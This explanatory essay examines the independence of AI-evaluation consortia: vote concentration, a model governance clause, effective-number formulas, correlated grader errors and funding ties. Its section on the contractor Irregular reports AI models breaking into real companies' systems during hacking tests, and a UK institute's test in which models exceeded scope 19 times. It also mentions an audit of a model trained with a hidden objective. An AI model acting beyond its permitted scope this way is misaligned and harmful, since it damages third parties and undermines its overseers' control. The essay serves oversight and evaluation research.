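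Larger members fairly often buy evaluators. Within a year of NIST's first member list, Deloitte had bought the business of Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, and Cisco had bought Robust Intelligence, which tested AI models for security flaws. All four companies were on the list. Under NIST's FAQs, a merger is an administrative matter in which the member sends its new name, identification number and proof of the change. A consortium whose members vote also has to decide what happens to the acquired member's vote.

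NIST's application form asks for an organisation's legal name and the name it uses in public. A consortium that sets limits per corporate group should also ask who ultimately controls the organisation, and require members to report any change within days.

### A board of nine

Suppose a consortium has nine board seats. Larkspur, its subsidiary Larkspur Cloud and a rival called Marden hold the three seats for developers. Fenwick, Brackwater and Tessel, a testing firm that Larkspur owns, hold the three for evaluators. An insurer, a university and a consumer charity hold the rest. Larkspur and its two companies therefore hold three of the nine seats, even though the board looks balanced.

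Larkspur's group therefore has three votes. It needs two more to reach a majority of five, whereas any other member needs four more. Suppose the group always votes together and everyone else is equally likely to vote yes or no. The group's votes decide the result whenever two, three or four of the other six members vote yes, which happens in 50 of the 64 possible combinations, or 78% of the time. Any other member decides the result 16% of the time, so the group is five times as likely to decide a vote, although it has only three times as many seats.

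Under the one-group rule, Larkspur keeps one seat and gives up the seats held by Larkspur Cloud and Tessel. The other members fill them by electing another developer and another testing firm, neither of which has an owner on the board. Each of the nine members now decides the result 27% of the time.

Larkspur then buys Brackwater. Without a merger clause, Larkspur's group has two votes again, and developers control four board members. With the clause, Brackwater stops voting when the companies sign the deal, and the members elect a new evaluator when the sale closes.

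| Stage | Votes of Larkspur's group | How often the group decides | How often another member decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the one-group rule | 3 of 9 | 78% | 16% |
| After the rule, with both seats refilled | 1 of 9 | 27% | 27% |
| After Larkspur buys Brackwater, without a merger clause | 2 of 9 | 55% | 23% |
| After the purchase, with a merger clause and the seat refilled | 1 of 9 | 27% | 27% |

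Real directors don't vote at random, and a large company's allies may give it more influence than these figures suggest. But the comparison shows why rule-writers shouldn't dismiss a second vote as a minor advantage.

The board next decides who should evaluate Larkspur's new model. The three developers have no vote on that, and Fenwick withdraws because it gets 28% of its income from Larkspur, so the remaining five directors choose. If Marden is the developer that owns a fifth of Fenwick, Fenwick must also withdraw when the board chooses Marden's evaluator, but it keeps its own seat because Marden doesn't control it.

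### A model clause

A consortium that oversees evaluations could adapt the following text:

1. Organisations under one ultimate controller are a single group. Control is the power to direct an organisation's decisions, whether through votes, appointments or a contract. Each group has one vote and no more than one seat on the board and on each committee. Individuals belong to their employer's group.
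2. The board has four categories: developers, evaluators, customers and insurers, and the public interest. The main business of a director's group decides the category. No category may fill more than a third of the seats.
3. Developers may not vote on the choice, pay or discipline of evaluators, or on their findings.
4. Directors leave the meeting when a decision affects their own group, its competitor, a shareholder in their organisation or a source of more than 15% of its income. If fewer than five directors remain, an outside panel decides.
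5. Members that agree to come under one controller must tell the secretariat within five working days of signing. The member being bought stops voting on the day of signing. If the sale closes, any extra seat becomes vacant, and the other members fill it from the same category within 60 days. If the sale fails, the vote returns.
6. Money gives nobody a seat, a vote or an early look at findings.
7. Two-thirds of the unaffected directors may allow an exception for up to one year. They must publish their reasons before it starts.

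The most likely objection to rules this strict is that they exclude people the field needs. Few organisations can assess a frontier model, and many of the best evaluators have worked for developers, accepted free credits from them or tested their models under contract. A board without any of these people might be independent but know too little to notice a bad evaluation.

The clause mainly limits who votes. Those people can still take part in the consortium, which weakens the objection. Larkspur's engineers can still explain its systems, and Tessel's staff can still design tests and comment on drafts. A former developer employee who now works for an evaluator can sit on the board. Some experts may lose interest in a body where they have no vote, which is a real drawback, but the last paragraph of the clause makes an exception for anyone the consortium can't replace.

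Strict rules are also easier to meet on a smaller board. A consortium that can't find nine suitable directors could start with six (two each from the developers, the evaluators and the public interest) and lower the minimum in paragraph 4 to three. If it can't fill even those seats, it can still publish guidance, but it should let somebody else choose the evaluators.

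## Counting the independent participants

One vote per corporate group stops a developer from multiplying its votes. An outsider still can't assume that nine directors from nine groups amount to nine separate opinions, because they may have the same funders, use the same tests or hire the same contractor. A checker can get from the published list to a more useful figure in four steps:

1. Count the names on the list.
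2. Merge the names that belong to one corporate group.
3. Remove every group with a disqualifying tie to the evaluated company.
4. Estimate the effective number, which is how many fully independent participants would give as much information as the ones that remain.

An organisation has a disqualifying tie if the company controls it, if either owns a stake in the other, or if more than 15% of its income comes from the company. Other significant business with the company also disqualifies it, as does a contract that lets the company block the organisation's report. A personal tie usually disqualifies only one person, so the organisation stays in the count if that person withdraws.

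Suppose fourteen organisations endorse a report on the safety of Larkspur's new model. Two of them are Larkspur's own subsidiaries and another two have the same parent, which leaves twelve groups. Four of the twelve drop out: Larkspur's own group, a large shareholder, a consultancy that sells Larkspur's products, and Fenwick, which gets 28% of its income from Larkspur. Eight remain. A journalist could report all this in one sentence:

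"Fourteen organisations endorsed the report. They belong to twelve corporate groups, eight of which have no disqualifying tie to Larkspur. Assuming a correlation of 0.1 to 0.5 between their errors, those eight groups are equivalent to roughly two to five fully independent ones."

The earlier hypothetical joint statement on an Anthropic model would do much worse. One of its four corporate groups is Anthropic's own and the other three have disqualifying ties to Anthropic, so the effective number of independent participants is zero under any assumption about correlation.

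A count also applies to only one claim at a time. OpenAI has four assessors, but if Apollo Research alone tests a particular claim about covert behaviour, the effective number of independent assessors for that claim is at most one.

### From correlation to an effective number

The usual formula for the effective number is N/(1+(N−1)ρ), where N is the number of participants left after the first three steps and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The correlation is 0 when one participant's errors don't help predict another's, and 1 when all the participants err together.

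The formula comes from the way errors average out. Suppose each participant estimates the same quantity, such as how often a model obeys harmful requests, and the errors have a variance of σ², a measure of how widely they spread. If the errors are unrelated, the average of N estimates has a variance of σ²/N. Correlated errors don't cancel out as well, so the variance of the average rises to σ²/N × (1+(N−1)ρ). The effective number is the number of unrelated estimates whose average would have the same variance.

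For twelve participants with ρ at 0.3, the sum is 12/(1 + 11 × 0.3), or 12/4.3, which is about 2.8.

| Participants | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 24 | 7.3 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

Recruiting more participants of the same kind soon adds little, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.3, doubling the membership from 12 to 24 raises the effective number by only about 0.25. Reducing ρ to 0.1, perhaps by having members write their own tests, would double the effective number for the original 12.

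The formula treats all participants as equally accurate, so it can't show that one excellent evaluator is worth more than three careless ones. It also misses constant bias. If every evaluator understates a risk by ten percentage points because they all want to be invited back, their average will be ten points too low however many take part. The correlation measures only how their errors vary together and may not reveal this bias, so the checks on ties to the company have to come first.

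### Concentrated funding

A different formula measures how concentrated the funding is. The checker squares each funder's share, adds the squares and divides 1 by the total. If three funders provide 50%, 30% and 20% of the money, the squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38, so there are effectively about 2.6 funders. Economists use the same sum of squares, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, to measure how far a few companies dominate a market.

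The formula weights funders by their share of the money, so a long list of donors doesn't guarantee a high count. An evaluator with eleven funders, one of which gives 90% and the others 1% each, effectively has only 1.2 funders. The calculation needs the amount each funder gave, which METR, for one, doesn't publish.

The two formulas can give the same answer. Suppose ten evaluators have one funder each, with one charity funding five of them, another three and a third two. If evaluators with the same funder always made the same errors, and those with different funders made unrelated errors, the average correlation across all pairs would be 0.31. With ten participants and that correlation, the first formula gives 2.6, the same as the formula that squares the funders' shares.

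The funding figure therefore describes an extreme case, in which the funder explains every shared error. Evaluators who share a funder don't always agree, so funding alone would normally leave the effective number of participants higher than this figure. But evaluators with different funders can share methods or staff, which would lower it. Reporting the number of effective funders separately is better than using it as the effective number of participants.

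### The cost of a shared blind spot

Averages matter less when the question is whether anyone will notice a dangerous flaw. Suppose four evaluators each miss a certain flaw 20% of the time. If their misses are unrelated, all four miss it in 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, of cases.

Now suppose that half of each evaluator's misses come from a test method that all four share. The method fails in 10% of cases, and when it does, nobody finds the flaw. In the other 90%, each evaluator still misses the flaw about 11% of the time for reasons of its own, so its total miss rate is still 20%. These separate misses rarely all coincide, so the chance that all four evaluators miss the flaw is almost exactly 10%. That is more than 60 times the figure for four independent evaluators, and only half the figure for a single evaluator.

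Hiring any number of additional evaluators who use the same method would leave the risk at 10%. Replacing one of the four with an evaluator who uses an unrelated method, and who also misses the flaw 20% of the time, would cut it to about 2%. A company that can pay for four evaluators should therefore choose at least one who uses a different method, even if that evaluator is no better than the others.

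The effective number slightly overstates the value of the four evaluators in this example. The correlation between two evaluators' misses is 0.44, so the four count as 1.7 independent evaluators. But 1.4 would be enough to reduce the chance of a complete miss to 10%. For rare and serious flaws, a checker should state the chance that everyone misses them if there is any basis for calculating it.

### Finding a value for ρ

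Hardly anyone measures ρ for AI evaluators, because that requires knowing when the evaluators are wrong. A consortium could measure it by planting flaws in test models. Suppose it plants 50, and Fenwick and Brackwater each miss ten. If their misses were unrelated, they would have about two in common. If they have six in common, the correlation is 0.5, and the two firms count as about 1.3 independent evaluators.

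Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran a small version of such a test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had less access to the model, did not. One planted flaw isn't enough to measure a correlation between the teams' results, but the same method would work with more flaws.

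Evaluators could borrow a measure from *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), which compares repeated answers from pairs of models. Among comparisons in which at least one model is wrong, it calculates how often both give the same wrong answer. For two of the four evaluators with the shared method, the equivalent figure would be 38%, compared with 11% if their misses were unrelated. This figure is easier to explain to a board than a correlation, but it can't be used directly in the formula.

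Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, had students at two universities separately write 27 versions of one program and ran each version on a million test cases. Different versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some problems are hard for everyone, so a ρ of exactly 0 is unrealistic even for evaluators with no ties.

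If nobody has measured ρ, it is more honest to report the effective number as a range, because a single figure such as 2.8 would suggest that somebody had. A reasonable convention is to calculate it at ρ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5. These values are a judgement, but evidence can narrow the range. Separate methods and raw data support a value near 0.1, while a common set of tests supports 0.5 or higher.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

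Evaluators often use a language model to score the tested model's answers, so even those with no common funder may rely on the same grader. NAAIMES (2026), the network of government institutes, calls automated grading "increasingly central" to measuring AI. Choosing graders from different developers helps less than one might expect.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random guessing among the wrong answers would have given 33%. On the other, with 349 models and usually more choices per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing.

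Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same basic design made more of the same mistakes. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and design. Evaluators want the most accurate grader available, so two who choose separately may still end up with graders that make many of the same mistakes.

Kim and colleagues also had some models judge others. A judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer. The effect was often stronger for models from the judge's own company, so an evaluator testing an Anthropic model should avoid using another Anthropic model as its only grader.

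In the study, a Google model and a model from another company, Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. Matching mistakes don't prove a connection, but a checker who finds two evaluators with nearly identical errors should ask whether they share a tool or a supplier.

Later results support the same conclusion. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a question incorrectly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one of the models was right on 98.4%.

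A consortium should follow up a credible finding from a single evaluator, even if the majority found nothing. An evaluator that finds a way around a model's safeguards can often demonstrate it to the others, whereas in a multiple-choice test nobody knows which lone model to believe.

There is less evidence that particular companies' models share errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. There were six questions that all four models got wrong, and the models made some of their shared errors with high confidence. But the sample was small, and not every comparison was statistically significant.

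None of these percentages can go into the formula as ρ. The 60% figure, for instance, covers only questions that both models got wrong and doesn't measure how often that happened. The studies also mostly used questions with known answers, which are easier to grade than a conversation that may or may not be dangerous. The studies are still good grounds for rejecting a ρ near 0 when evaluators rely on automated grading. Evaluators can reduce the problem by having people grade a random sample of the answers and publishing how often the automated grades differed from theirs.

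### Irregular and its four customers

Developers can also share a contractor. Before developers release AI models, Irregular, a Tel Aviv company, tests how well the models can hack. It has about 45 employees and has raised roughly $80 million in venture capital, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* In 2026, four developers confirmed that their models had broken into outside organisations' systems during Irregular's tests.

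| Developer | Public confirmation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Three incidents, in six test runs |
| OpenAI | 4 August | A model broke into a real website that had the same name as a fictional target |
| Meta | 5 August | A model exploited a security flaw in another company's service |
| Google | 18 September | Gemini entered three companies' systems in May |

The tests used made-up companies as targets. OpenAI (2026) explains that its models were told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake left them connected. When a fictional company's name matched a real web address, the model attacked the real site. Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it normally checks such names but overlooked this one.

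The fault was hard to spot because it seldom had any effect. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found only six, or about one in 23,500, in which its models had reached a real organisation. Irregular says these incidents usually occurred hundreds of steps into a simulation, and that the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity anyway.

It also took time to learn how many developers were involved. *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) quoted an Irregular spokesperson who called Meta's case the "exact same" issue that Anthropic had disclosed. Martin (2026) asked Irregular on 7 August whether any other clients had been affected, and it declined to answer (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google confirmed its case six weeks later, after a Wall Street Journal report, according to Hindustan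 Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Irregular had told all the affected developers in late July. Google said it hadn't needed to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked. During those six weeks, a checker relying on public statements would have found only three of the four developers.

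Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario, but Anthropic says each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. The most likely shared cause is the open internet connection, which could have affected several scenarios, but Irregular had not finished its audit when it published its account.

The evidence from Irregular amounted to one outside check, though a reader who saw all four developers mention outside hacking tests might have counted four. The incidents don't show that Irregular measured the models' hacking skills wrongly or favoured any client. But a mistake in its scoring could have reached four developers the same way as the mistake in its set-up, and comparing their results wouldn't have exposed it.

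Another evaluator's failure that summer had a different cause. The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given models internet access during a hacking test, and the models went beyond the test's scope 19 times. Two of those events involved an OpenAI model, according to OpenAI, and the rest involved another developer's models. The institute noticed unusual data transfers and contained the activity within about an hour. Both evaluators had underestimated what models might do with an internet connection, so their errors were somewhat related. But they had separate test environments and monitoring, so a developer is better off using both evaluators than having Irregular run two tests.

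Any joint report should name the contractors its participants used and identify which results came from them. If three of five participants hired the same contractor for their hacking tests, the three count as one on that subject. They can still count separately on subjects where each did its own work.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's shared ties

The AI Evaluator Forum is a harder case, because most of the known ties between its twelve members are indirect. Bak-Coleman's map, published on 28 November 2026, links billionaires who invest in AI companies to charities, and the charities to evaluators. It also shows people moving between all of these organisations. He warns that the map is not exhaustive and that he used AI extensively to make it, so each link needs checking against the organisations' own records.

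His article discusses four members by name: METR, Transluce, Guidelight and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT). He treats CDT as an exception to the network of charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. CDT is therefore less likely to share the other members' assumptions and may be more independent of them. But it has long accepted donations from large technology companies, which may make it less independent of some developers.

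Public records support some of the personal links but would mislead anyone who relied on them alone. Page Hedley signed the AI Evaluator Forum's September letter as Guidelight's chief executive, which matches Bak-Coleman's account. Rajiv Dattani signed as co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and the letter doesn't mention his seat on METR's board or his past role at Transluce. The Forum lists affiliations only to identify the signatories.

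The letter also has more names than organisations. Its notable signatories include three people from Transluce and two from the Secure AI Project. Someone counting organisations would count each group of colleagues once, and even then the letter wouldn't represent their employers' official views.

Transluce presented the Forum's launch event, and its invitation, *AI Evaluator Forum*, lists eight speakers. It lists two as being from Transluce. It describes a third, Conrad Stosz, only as a former acting director of the US government's AI testing institute, though he is now Transluce's head of governance. With Stosz counted under Transluce, the speakers come from six organisations: Transluce, METR, RAND, SecureBio, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute and the University of Illinois. Speaking at a launch doesn't make an organisation a member, so this list doesn't establish who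 belongs to the Forum.

These records don't show funding. To confirm a funding link, a checker has to find the grant in the charity's database or tax return and note its date and size. A grant that ended five years ago is a weak reason to expect shared errors today.

### Whether a common funder means common findings

Many people in the field would object that the same charity can fund evaluators who disagree. Governments often fund rival laboratories, and university physicists with public grants still count as separate researchers. A funder that wants reliable answers has good reason to support groups with different methods.

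People can reach different results from the same evidence. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same data and asked them whether football referees were more likely to send off players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine didn't. The teams were all working on the same question in one project, but their choices of statistical method were enough to produce different results.

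Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine the same structure in the oil, tobacco or drug industries. The evidence for his side is strongest in the drug industry. In a Cochrane review, *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, Lundh and colleagues (2017) found that studies sponsored by manufacturers were about 27% more likely than other studies to report favourable results for a product. But the comparison is only partly apt, because a manufacturer sells the product under study and a charity that funds AI evaluators doesn't, although some of its donors may own shares in a developer.

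A common funder probably has more influence on which questions evaluators ask than on how they answer them. A charity worried about human extinction will tend to support people who test whether models can help make bioweapons or deceive their developers. Those evaluators could disagree sharply about a test result while none of them examined whether a model gives worse medical advice to poor patients. Their errors would be very highly correlated on that subject, even though the correlation was low on the subjects they covered.

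A shared funder is therefore a reason to check two evaluators' topics and methods for overlap, but not to merge them into one participant. If they won't disclose enough to rule out overlap, the upper part of the range for ρ is appropriate. If they have publicly contradicted each other on the same question, a lower value is fairer.

### The Forum in four steps

Suppose all twelve members endorsed one finding about a released OpenAI model. The table shows how far the public evidence would take a checker.

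| Count | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Names listed | 12 | Bak-Coleman's count of the members |
| Corporate groups | At most 12 | He reports shared people and funders, but no common controller |
| Groups with no disqualifying tie to OpenAI | Not established | Needs a check of each member's income, business and contracts |
| Effective number | About 2 to 6 if all twelve pass | Assumes a ρ of 0.1 to 0.5 |

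Two members can share directors and still count as separate groups, but their bylaws would show whether anyone controls both. The third figure depends on the claim as well as the company. Transluce, for example, could stay in the count for a claim about a released model but not for one about an internal model. Guidelight would stay in the count despite Hedley's old job at OpenAI, because he left more than a year ago and only has to disclose it.

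The missing figure matters less than it seems to. If only six members passed, the effective number would be about two to four, so the lower end would hardly move. Whether the members used separate methods would affect the answer more than whether a few of them dropped out. A careful journalist could write:

The Forum's twelve members belong to at most twelve corporate groups. The number of members with no disqualifying tie to OpenAI has not been established. Even if none has such a tie, the twelve may be equivalent to only two to six fully independent evaluators, assuming a correlation between their errors of 0.1 to 0.5.

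The Forum could test the assumption by giving its members the same set of models with planted flaws, forbidding them to share findings, and publishing which flaws each member missed.
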